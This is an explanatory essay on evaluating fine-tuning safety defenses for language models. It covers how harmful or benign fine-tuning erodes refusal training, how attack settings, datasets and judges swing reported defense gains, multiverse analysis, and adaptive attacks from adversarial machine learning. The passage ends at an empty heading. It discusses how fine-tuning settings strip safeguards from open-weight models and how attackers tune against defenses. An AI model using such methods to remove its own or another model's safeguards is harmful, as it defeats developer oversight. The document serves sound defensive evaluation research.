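# How far reported gains from fine-tuning safety defenses depend on attack settings, datasets and judges

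## What a fine-tuning safety defense is and how one is tested

A fine-tuning safety defense is a method meant to keep a language model refusing harmful requests after someone trains it further. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Fine-tuning changes those weights by training the model on new examples. Companies and hobbyists routinely fine-tune general models, for example to follow a house format or handle medical questions. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behavior, sometimes when nobody intended it to. Dozens of defenses have since been proposed, and the papers that introduce them usually report how much less harmful a defended model is than an undefended one after both have been fine-tuned.

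### Refusal training and why it wears off

A model first learns from a very large body of text, in a phase called pretraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard practice that follows, in which the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, typically by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with the answers the developer wants, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model is trained toward the ones they prefer. Neither method deletes what the model learned in pretraining. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model still represents harmful content internally, and refusal training only makes those representations lead to a refusal instead of an answer.

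Fine-tuning on harmful examples reverses this because the new data pair harmful requests with compliant answers. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model answer harmful requests. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes this to the training objective, which rewards doing the task but not staying safe. Guo and colleagues measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and modify) that Meta released in 2024. After they trained it on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the share of harmful test requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

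The damage seems shallow. About ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate back to zero after such a run. Just starting each answer with a stock apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of the model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another.

Researchers do not agree on how fine-tuning weakens safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible explanations, including that refusal depends on the first few words of an answer, that it sits in a small share of the weights, and that fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its pretrained state. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training on an unrelated task may at first move the weights in directions that do not harm safety, then curve into ones that do. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model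 on its own answers to a set of questions, and separately on human-written answers to the same questions. Training on the model's own answers did far less damage, which suggests that the main cause is new content rather than training itself.

### Three situations and three stages of defense

A user with no ill intent may download an open-weight model, fine-tune it for a task, and make it less safe in the process. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls this accidental tampering. Fraser and colleagues suspect that most well-meaning developers don't know they are deploying a less safe model.

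*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a service in which a provider fine-tunes models for customers. The customer controls only the uploaded data, while the provider chooses the training method and all the settings, then hosts the finished model. Some of the uploaded examples may be harmful, either because the customer added them deliberately or because the customer never checked the data. In both cases, the model's harmful answers come from the provider's servers, and the provider may be liable for them.

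An adversary who holds open weights controls every part of the attack and can retry as often as the budget allows. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that the adversary can trivially switch off any filter outside the model, and that the developer cannot recall a release. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues hold that enough training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can at best make removing them onerous.

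These situations call for different standards of proof. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns what a typical user will do by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns what any adversary could do on purpose. A defense that is worthless against deliberate attacks might still be worth having to prevent accidents.

Defenses also differ in when they act. Before release, a developer can alter the safety training or the pretraining data so that the model still refuses harmful requests after later changes. During fine-tuning, whoever runs the job can filter the data, mix in safety examples or limit how much the weights change. After fine-tuning, someone can repair the finished model. Surveys use similar stages, though Huang and colleagues count the filtering of pretraining data as a separate one.

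| Situation | Who runs the fine-tuning | Before release | During fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The user | Yes, if the developer built it in | Yes, if the user chooses to | Yes, if the user chooses to |
| Provider | The provider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversary with open weights | The adversary | Yes | No | No |

The last row depends on who controls the fine-tuning and the resulting model. An adversary will not run a safer training procedure or repair the model afterward, so only protections the developer built into the weights can help. An ordinary user might well cooperate. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for example, presents a patch for open-weight models that someone has already fine-tuned. Providers have the widest choice, and *Antibody* (2026) notes that repair after fine-tuning gives them more control over what they release. However, Huang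 and colleagues observe that repeating the full safety training after every customer's job would be expensive and could spoil the customization the customer paid for.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired attacks and defenses from different stages and found that single-stage defenses rarely carried over to other stages.

### One evaluation, step by step

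The evaluator starts with a defended model and an otherwise identical undefended one, and applies the same procedure to both. They must first choose the model family and size, and whether to start from a model already trained to refuse or from an unaligned one that they align themselves. Huang and colleagues find both practices in the literature. The evaluator can test the weights that a defense's developers released or apply the defense themselves, which also requires choosing its settings.

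The tester next chooses the fine-tuning data, including the share that is harmful, usually written *p*. With 1,000 examples and *p* = 0.1, the model trains on 100 harmful examples; *p* = 0 is the benign case. At each training step, the program takes a handful of examples, works out which change to the weights would make the answers in those examples more likely, and moves the weights that way. The number of examples per step is the batch size.

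The learning rate sets the size of each update to the model, and it can decide the outcome by itself. Huang and colleagues chose a low rate for their own demonstration partly because they had seen that it kept the model's harmfulness from rising much while still letting it learn the task. A low rate is a sensible choice for a provider, but an adversary can use a higher one.

The schedule is the rule for how the learning rate changes during a run. The rate may stay constant or decay, often along a cosine curve. Many runs begin with a warmup, during which the rate climbs from near zero to its full value. Two of the settings that Qi and colleagues tested differ only in their schedules. One has 30 warmup steps followed by a constant rate, and the other has 100 followed by a cosine decay.

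An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Fraser and colleagues trained on 14,624 examples for five epochs with a batch size of 64, or about 1,140 steps. Papers give the length of an attack in epochs, steps or examples, so readers need the batch size to compare lengths across papers.

The evaluator must also decide how much of the model to train. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, whose size is called the rank. This takes much less computing power. Finally, the evaluator chooses the seed, a number that fixes the random parts of the run, such as the order of the training examples.

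All of this makes up one attack setting, and there are many reasonable settings. Hossain and colleagues searched over six run lengths, two schedules, four LoRA ranks and three chat templates (the markers that wrap a conversation in the model's input). That makes 144 combinations for a LoRA attack, before counting the learning rate, which could be anywhere between one millionth and one thousandth.

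After fine-tuning, the evaluator gives the model test prompts. Fraser and colleagues used 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, spread evenly across 44 kinds of risk. The test prompts should not repeat the harmful examples used in training, or the test would partly measure memorization.

The model's responses depend on the decoding temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely next word. At higher temperatures, it sometimes chooses a less likely one, so it can refuse a prompt on one try and answer the same prompt on the next. Fraser and colleagues ran their prompts at both 0 and 0.7.

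A judge then labels each response. Huang and colleagues describe three kinds of judge in use: a search for stock phrases, a classifier trained for content moderation, and a large model such as GPT-4 that rates harm on a five-point scale. Their labels sometimes differ, and some are wrong. The harmfulness score is the share of responses that the judge labels harmful, or the mean of its ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Many papers call the share an attack success rate.

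The remaining step is to check the model's capability. To test a defense, Huang and colleagues require that a defended model learn the customer's task about as well as an undefended one. To test an attack, Hossain and colleagues count it only if the model loses no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, their search for the most harmful version of one model, Qwen3-8B, cut its accuracy from 59% to 18%, leaving it little help to a criminal.

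Such a rule can change which result is reported. The 100-example run that took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 75.4% also lowered its score on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, from 68.6% to 55.0%. An evaluator with a 10% limit would discard that run, because the score fell by a fifth. A LoRA run on 5,000 examples, which reached 44.8%, would be kept because it lowered the model's score by only about 5%. Excluding the first run makes sense for an adversary who wants competent assistance, but an ordinary user who has just deployed the weakened model has a safety problem whether or not the run is counted.

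### The defense gain

The result of the whole exercise is a difference between two harmfulness scores. Write *H* for the harmfulness score, *a* for the attack setting and *m* for the way of measuring, which takes in the prompts, the temperature, the judge and any capability limit. The defense gain is then

G(a, m) = H(undefended; a, m) − H(defended; a, m).

Hossain and colleagues checked their own copies of published defenses that act before a model is released. After a LoRA attack, an undefended Llama-2-7B scored 0.18 for harm and a copy with the defense Booster scored 0.03, a gain of 0.15. In a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a defense called CTRL lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.37, a gain of 0.21. CTRL has the larger gain, but Booster removed five sixths of the measured harm and CTRL little more than a third. The gain can never exceed the undefended score, so a weak attack limits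 the gain a defense can show. Reports therefore need to give both scores along with their difference.

Figures that Guo and colleagues published for another purpose show how far *G* can move with *a*. One of their models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra refusal training on roughly 10,000 examples. They did not propose this training as a defense, but it is about the simplest one a developer could apply before release, and the model without it serves as the undefended comparison. The prompts and the judge are the same throughout, and all the training data are benign.

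| Attack setting | H, undefended (%) | H, extra refusal training (%) | G (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 100 Alpaca examples | 75.4 | 59.6 | +15.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 71.2 | 67.6 | +3.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples from Dolly, a similar dataset | 66.9 | 64.5 | +2.4 |
| LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples | 2.4 | 11.0 | −8.6 |
| LoRA, 5,000 Alpaca examples | 44.8 | 31.2 | +13.6 |

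The extra training appears to help modestly in the top row but to backfire with LoRA on 100 examples, so a paper's conclusion would depend on which setting it reported. The averages come from only two seeds, so the smaller gains could easily be noise.

A gain at one setting therefore supports a claim only about that setting. A defense can show a large gain at one learning rate and still give no protection at another. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) formalizes this distinction: a guarantee against a single attack is "attack-relative", while a guarantee against a family of attacks must hold for every attack in it. Because adversaries can choose from a family of attacks, the main results of Hossain and colleagues compare each model at its own worst setting, which is a different quantity from *G* at a shared setting.

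Some evidence suggests that published gains will shrink under outside testing. Casper and colleagues report that papers on defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers find that the best defenses resist several hundred fine-tuning steps. These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because one counts examples and the other counts steps, and 300 steps at a batch size of 64 use 19,200 examples. But at least one defense, TAR, came with a claim of resistance to 5,000 steps, which can be compared directly with the outside testers' figure. It remains unclear for which attack settings *a* and measurement methods *m* a published *G* stays well above zero.

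## Researcher degrees of freedom and multiverse analysis

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the early 2010s, when many published findings began to look unreliable, partly because a result could depend heavily on choices that nobody reported. The methods they developed in response also suit the testing of defenses, though a fine-tuning run differs from a psychology dataset in important ways.

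### How an honest analysis can mislead

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analyzing data, such as when to stop recruiting participants, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. Most of these decisions have several defensible answers. For example, in roughly 30 articles from one journal, the paper found cutoffs for a "too slow" reaction time that ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds.

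To show the damage, Simmons and colleagues ran an experiment that produced an impossible result. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After an adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger. The *p*-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the song had no effect, was 0.040, below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The data were real, but the researchers had used several degrees of freedom that their short write-up did not mention.

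They also simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect for each scenario. A single fixed test gives a false positive in 5% of such experiments. When the simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures or their average, the rate rose to 9.5%. Adding 10 participants per group whenever the first test found no significant effect gave a rate of 7.7%. When the researcher could do both, and could also choose control variables and which experimental conditions to report, the rate reached 60.7%.

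*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that the problem of researcher degrees of freedom extends well beyond fishing for a result. If *y* is the data, φ the analyst's choices and *T* the resulting test, a researcher who fixes φ in advance computes T(y; φ), while one who fishes computes *T* for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that researchers usually compute T(y; φ(y)), meaning that they run only one test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. One of their examples is a study of men's arm circumference and views on redistribution. The predicted pattern was not significant among the American participants until the researchers dropped two survey questions that they judged unreliable. That decision may have been sensible, but it depended on the data, so readers could no longer take the *p*-value at face value.

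The same thing can happen to someone testing a defense. Suppose they fine-tune the undefended model on harmful data and it barely changes. They reasonably conclude that the attack is too weak and raise the learning rate. The undefended model then becomes harmful but the defended one does not, and they write up the result. If the defended model had also failed, they might just as reasonably have decided that the new rate was unrealistic, or gone back to improve the defense. Their procedure favors settings at which the defense looks good, even though they never picked the best of several finished results.

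Expertise doesn't seem to reduce the variation in analysts' results much. In a large replication project published in *Nature* in 2026, many analysts worked independently on the same questions. According to the Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*, experienced researchers with strong statistical backgrounds were as likely as the others to reach divergent results.

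Selecting the best of several results can inflate a defense's reported gain. Suppose a defense does nothing, and chance variation between runs gives its measured gain a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of five independent runs will show a gain of about 6 points on average, and the best of 600 about 15. Gelman and Loken note that selection matters much less when real effects are large and measurements precise, so chance is a poor explanation for a gain of 60 points. But a gain that large may exist only in a narrow range of settings, and repeating the test in the same setting would not show this.

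### Running every reasonable analysis

Steegen et al. (2016) proposed a "multiverse analysis", in which researchers list the reasonable options for each decision, run the analysis under every combination and report all the results. Fixing one analysis in advance prevents researchers from choosing it after seeing the results, but it doesn't show readers what the other combinations would have produced.

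Their example was a study reporting that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects women's religiosity and politics, with opposite effects on single women and women in relationships. The original analysis of religiosity in the first sample gave *p* = 0.012. Steegen et al. identified five arbitrary decisions, including which days of the cycle count as fertile and who counts as single. They took many of the alternatives from the original researchers' earlier papers. This made 180 combinations. They removed 60 as inconsistent, such as those that excluded women by one measure of cycle length but dated their cycles by another. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result.

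For four of the five outcomes, between 42% and 57% of the 210 combinations in the second sample gave a significant result. A grid of all the *p*-values helped explain why. For religiosity and social attitudes, much depended on how the analyst classified women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner", an answer that could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. Researchers can thus use a multiverse to find what they need to measure better. Steegen et al. concluded that a clearer question would remove this choice and shrink the first multiverse from 120 combinations to 40.

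In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) developed a way to display and test such results. A specification is one complete set of analysis choices. They include a specification if it fits the theory under test, is statistically valid and does not merely duplicate another. The upper panel of their chart plots each specification's estimate as a dot, ordered from lowest to highest. The lower panel has a row for each analysis option, with a mark below the dot of every specification that used it. If the marks for one option cluster at one end, that option probably explains the high or low estimates there.

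They applied this to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 found an effect in the claimed direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. The near-unanimity about direction is weaker evidence than it appears, because all the specifications use the same storms and so tend to err together. To allow for this, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the storms 500 times, which removes any real connection between names and deaths, and reran every specification each time. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, so the result from the real data was not unusual. A second study, on whether employers call back applicants with distinctively Black names less often, passed the same test easily, with 85 of 90 specifications significant.

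### From psychology to machine learning

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) suggested treating hyperparameters, the settings of a training run, as researcher degrees of freedom. Reported improvements in machine learning often come from changed hyperparameters rather than the new method, so the paper proposed reporting results for all reasonable values. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) then did this for two disputed claims.

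A learning rate can take any value in a range, so nobody can try them all. Bell and colleagues ran a sample of settings and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts results between the sampled points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They chose each new batch of settings to reduce the uncertainty over the whole range. An ordinary hyperparameter search would concentrate on the settings likely to score best, and could miss how results vary across the rest.

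Their first case study concerned optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. Adam, a popular optimizer, adjusts the step size separately for each weight. An influential 2017 paper reported that a simpler rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, gives better results. Two later replications tuned ε, a small constant in Adam that most people don't tune, and found that SGD's advantage disappeared. Bell and colleagues point out that a single setting at which Adam does better refutes the claim that SGD is always better, but is weak evidence about which is better in general.

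They trained an image classifier with SGD and with Adam at 96 combinations of learning rate and ε, and compared accuracy on new images. SGD was more accurate over a wide range of learning rates above about 0.001. Adam was more accurate below that and, with less certainty, at the highest rates. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference, and ε for almost none. So a researcher could have supported either side of the dispute by choosing a learning rate.

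Each comparison used the same learning rate for both optimizers, just as the defense gain *G* compares two models under the same attack. Someone choosing an optimizer in practice would tune each one separately, and Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice of optimizer may then matter little. An adversary can likewise tune an attack to the defended model, so a large gain at a shared attack setting may disappear when each model faces an attack tuned to it.

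The second case study examined the large-batch generalization gap, a reported tendency for models trained with large batches to do worse on new data. Bell and colleagues varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192, along with the learning rate, across three model designs and three image datasets. They found no consistent evidence of a gap once they accounted for the learning rate, because accuracy held up at large batch sizes as long as the learning rate rose too. An experimenter who increased the batch size but kept the learning rate fixed could easily have found a gap.

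This conclusion is less secure than the first. Of 224 runs, 9 failed to converge and 115 more fell short of 99% accuracy on their training data, so the analysis uses only the remaining 100. On one of the three datasets, no model generalized to new images. The statistical test also gave only weak evidence of an interaction between batch size and learning rate, favoring one by less than 2 to 1, or about 3 to 1 without that dataset. However, the pattern on the other two datasets looked much the same for all three model designs.

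### A multiverse for one defense

In a hypothetical evaluation of one defense, the evaluator picks 5 learning rates, 4 training lengths, 3 datasets, 2 fine-tuning methods (full fine-tuning and LoRA) and 5 seeds, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 600 attack settings. Three judges score the responses, which gives 1,800 values of the defense gain. Each attack setting takes two fine-tuning runs, one on the defended model and one on the undefended model, so the evaluation takes 1,200 runs. Adding a judge requires no further training because every judge can score the same stored responses.

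*Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (Wayland, Coupette and Rieck, 2024) sorts the choices in a machine-learning multiverse into algorithm, implementation and data. For a defense, it matters more who makes the choice. The judge is an analyst choice, because only the evaluator picks it. Changing the judge resembles changing an exclusion rule in psychology, since the responses stay the same and only their interpretation differs. Disagreement between judges therefore leaves the evaluator unsure how harmful the responses are. The learning rate is an attacker choice, because a real adversary would pick it. Changing it produces a different model, so the gain itself may change. If the gain does vary with the learning rate, the evaluator has learned at which rates the defense works, and an adversary will use one at which it doesn't.

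Suppose that the results, averaged over everything except the learning rate, look like this:

| Learning rate | Values of *G* | Mean *H*, undefended | Mean *H*, defended | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 360 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Second | 360 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Middle | 360 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Fourth | 360 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Highest | 360 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

A paper that used only the middle learning rate would report that the defense removed 80% of the measured harm. That would be accurate, and the usual robustness checks would support it. The researchers could vary the seed, the dataset, the training length, the fine-tuning method and the judge, get 360 results with an average gain of 0.48, and still see no sign that the defense fails at higher learning rates.

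A specification curve of the full experiment would arrange the 1,800 gains from lowest to highest, with 22 rows of marks underneath: five for the learning rates, four for the training lengths, three for the datasets, two for the methods, five for the seeds and three for the judges. A plot of every gain may be unreadable. For the hurricane data, Simonsohn and colleagues plotted only the 50 highest estimates, the 50 lowest and a random 200 of the rest. The marks for the middle learning rate would gather on the right, where the gains are largest. If the marks for each seed were spread evenly, the seed would have little systematic effect.

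Gains near zero, at the left end of the curve, would come from both the lowest learning rate, where the attack makes neither model harmful, and the highest, where it makes both harmful. These cases have opposite implications for safety, so the curve should also show both models' harmfulness scores, perhaps as a pair of dots.

The 1,800 results are also not 1,800 independent pieces of evidence. Three judges scoring the same responses will often make the same mistakes. More seriously, every run starts from one of the same two models. If a lucky seed in defensive training made the defended model harder to attack, most of the gains will be positive together, much as the hurricane estimates were. The evaluator would have to apply the defense several times from scratch to detect this.

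Readers are unlikely to imagine the missing results. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people data analyses by an AI agent and asked what they believed before and after. People who saw only one valid analysis with an extreme result moved their beliefs too far toward it. Those who saw several alternatives ended closer to the middle of the full range of results, and three alternatives worked about as well as nine. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely thought of specific alternatives.

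### When poor specifications drown out good ones

The quality of a multiverse analysis depends on the options it includes, and a recent dispute in political science shows how much those options can matter. In *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) tried to measure how far results in their field depend on modeling choices by varying several of them at once, including the control variables, the sample and the method for calculating standard errors.

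Katrin Auspurg of LMU Munich reanalyzed the study and objected in a letter to the same journal. According to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), she argued that combining options mechanically includes models nobody could justify, whose erratic results can hide a robust finding and greatly exaggerate the uncertainty. She prefers a few carefully chosen models to billions of regressions. The Social Policy Association's post on the study, *Taking stock of welfare state determinants*, maintains that all the combinations came from reasonable and widely used decisions. It also mentions a rerun that excluded specifications with two known statistical flaws.

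Auspurg's objection applies fairly strongly to defenses. In the invented example, suppose the evaluator adds two even lower learning rates, at which the undefended model again scores 0.05 and the defended one 0.04. The mean gain falls from 0.18 to 0.13, so the defense looks weaker. But the share of learning rates at which the defended model stays below 0.15 rises from three in five to five in seven, so by that measure the defense looks stronger. Both changes result only from the evaluator's choice of learning rates.

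Combining options mechanically also causes problems, because a learning rate that suits LoRA can ruin a model under full fine-tuning, and one that suits full fine-tuning may be too low for LoRA to have much effect. An evaluator might therefore drop the highest rate for full fine-tuning and the lowest for LoRA. Each exclusion removes 60 attack settings, leaving 480 settings and 1,440 results.

The usual reply to Auspurg is that every option needs a justification, as the original papers on multiverse analysis already required. Steegen et al. add that if one option is clearly the best, variation across the others is uninformative. But researchers often disagree about which options are justified, and someone who narrows them too early may remove the disagreement that the analysis should expose. Publishing every result with the reason for each option would help, because skeptics could then drop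 the options they reject and look at the remaining results. Adding unjustified options distorts averages and shares far more than it distorts the full set of results.

Justification will matter more as alternatives get easier to generate. In a statistics blog post, *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica (2026) observes that an AI agent can already build a multiverse for an empirical paper with almost no effort. For a defense, it is mostly analyst choices, such as the judge, that are this easy to vary, since a new attack setting still requires new training runs.

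### What counts as a reasonable fine-tuning run

The simplest test is whether other researchers use the setting. Steegen et al. relied on it partly because they wanted options that the original researchers would accept. It is a weak test for an attack, because an adversary has no reason to follow convention. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that research choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis, and this is true of learning rates. A setting may be common only because one early paper used it and later ones copied it.

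A setting should count as reasonable if the user or attacker in the defense's claim would plausibly use it. If the claim is about accidental damage, reasonable settings are those that teach a model an ordinary task well. If it is about a provider's fine-tuning service, only the customer's data should vary much. If it is about an adversary with open weights, any setting that the adversary has the resources to use and that leaves a useful model is reasonable, even if it is unusual. The same learning rate can therefore belong in the multiverse for one claim but not in the multiverse for another.

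An evaluator might also require that fine-tuning work, as Bell and colleagues did when they discarded every model that had not learned its training data. A capability constraint, such as the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues set, serves a similar purpose. However, some defenses might succeed by making harmful fine-tuning fail, and discarding failed runs would then discard the defense's successes. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend reporting computational failures as results of the multiverse. An evaluator could use the undefended model to decide whether an attack works at a given setting, then report the defended model's results at that setting, including any collapse in capability.

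A fine-tuning setting can show that a defense resists attack only if the same setting makes the undefended model harmful. If the undefended model stays safe, the setting shouldn't count as an attack that the defense survived. That result is still informative for ordinary users, because it means that they can fine-tune safely at that setting without a defense.

Redundancy is easier to judge. Learning rates of 0.00010 and 0.00011 will usually give nearly the same result, so including both gives that region extra weight in any average. Values spaced by a constant factor, such as 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, cover the range better. Runs that differ only in their seed are near-duplicates by design, but they measure chance variation, so the evaluator should keep them and group their results.

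Multiverse analysis still requires judgment because, as Linde and colleagues point out, choosing which combinations to include is itself a researcher degree of freedom. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes that many experts choose them, so that no one team can add or omit options to suit itself. Bell and colleagues argue that a range of values is still easier to defend on principle than a single value, and that stating the range exposes the assumption to criticism. For example, if an evaluator reports testing learning rates only up to 0.0001, readers know that higher rates still need testing.

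## Worst-case testing in adversarial machine learning

A multiverse analysis shows how a result varies across reasonable settings, but an attacker needs only one setting where the defense fails. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems, have spent more than a decade learning how to test defenses against such attackers. Much of their early work was on image classifiers.

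### How image-classifier defenses kept failing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to cause a model to make a mistake. To find one for an image classifier, an attacker typically computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, then takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Developers of a defense report their classifier's accuracy when an attacker can alter each image only within a small limit.

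In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted that year by a leading conference. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient, which kept standard attacks from finding adversarial examples that still existed. Some of the seven included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. By working around the bad gradients, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

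One of the seven defenses re-encoded each pixel as a string of ones and zeros. Its developers combined this with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone achieved roughly 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. A more thorough attack, of a kind that the developers of another defense had dismissed as "computationally impossible", reduced their classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

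The other two defenses used adversarial training without degrading the gradient, and their developers' claims held up under worst-case testing. However, even the better of the two was correct less than half the time under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of obfuscated gradients. For example, an attack that takes many steps does no better than one that takes a single step, or an attacker who may make bigger changes does not succeed more often. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound, even though the list misses some cases.

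### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that any test without one is fundamentally flawed. Existing attacks and their default settings suit existing defenses, so they may well fail against a new defense for reasons a determined attacker could overcome.

Their guidance begins with the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without it, nobody can say what result would refute the developers' claim. It should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, because developers can't count on keeping a method secret. Critics should also stay within the stated threat model. If they break a defense by going outside it, they may learn something useful, but they haven't refuted the claim.

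Carlini and colleagues express one common measure of robustness as an average over images of a maximum over attacks:

average over images *x* [ max over allowed changes to *x* of the classifier's loss ].

The loss measures how wrong the classifier is. A few hundred random images are enough to estimate its average, but random sampling does not find its maximum. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas an adversary searches for it on purpose.

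*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses their developers had tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still bypassed all thirteen of the recent defenses they attacked, which came from leading conferences.

Many of the developers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without asking what would break their own. Others had built attacks so complicated that parts of them interfered with each other. In one case the developers seemed to have done everything right, and Tramèr and colleagues expected the defense to hold. It tried to detect altered images using a separate detector for each type of object. The developers had tried to fool all the detectors at once, although an attacker needs to fool only one. A simpler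 attack that concentrated on one detector reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, since for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. AI agents have since begun to do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of real image-classifier defenses, up from 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. The strongest combination of agents broke 37%. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

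A sweep of fine-tuning settings is also an automated attack, so the highest harmfulness score it finds is only a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve. The sweep probably underestimates the achievable score by more for a defended model, because researchers know good settings for fine-tuning ordinary models but have had little time to find the best ones for a new defense. Even a wide sweep will therefore tend to overstate how much the defense helps.

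### Doubling the attacker's effort

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether an attack stopped too early by plotting its success against the number of steps and confirming that doubling the steps would not raise it. If success is still rising, the defense may look robust only because the evaluator stopped the attack too soon. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and they cite cases in which image attacks needed a million.

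The check needs a small change for fine-tuning because too much training can ruin a model, but an attacker can save copies during training and keep the best one. Let *M*(*n*) be the highest harmfulness score among the usable models that an attacker can produce with effort *n* or less. Then *M*(*n*) never falls as *n* grows, and the check is whether *M*(2*n*) is noticeably higher than *M*(*n*).

Effort can mean the number of runs as well as their length. Suppose an attack breaks a defense on 20% of random seeds. An evaluator who runs it once will probably report that the defense held. The chance of breaking the defense at least once is 67% with five runs and 89% with ten.

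Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied this idea to fine-tuning defenses by measuring harmfulness and capability repeatedly during a long attack. They point out that the developer must commit to a defense before release, while the attacker decides how long to train afterward. All 72 of their attacks on defended models left the model more harmful than it was at release. They also suggest that harmful training may have little effect on some defended models at first, then increase harmfulness faster later. If so, a single doubling of effort could fall entirely within the early period and miss the danger, so plotting results over a wide range of effort is safer.

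Attack effort also matters when the attacker doesn't change the model's weights. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), one language model attacked another through outside content that the target was processing. The attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time when only the first round counted, but between 7.9% and 16.8% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds to learn from the responses.

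### The same pattern in language models

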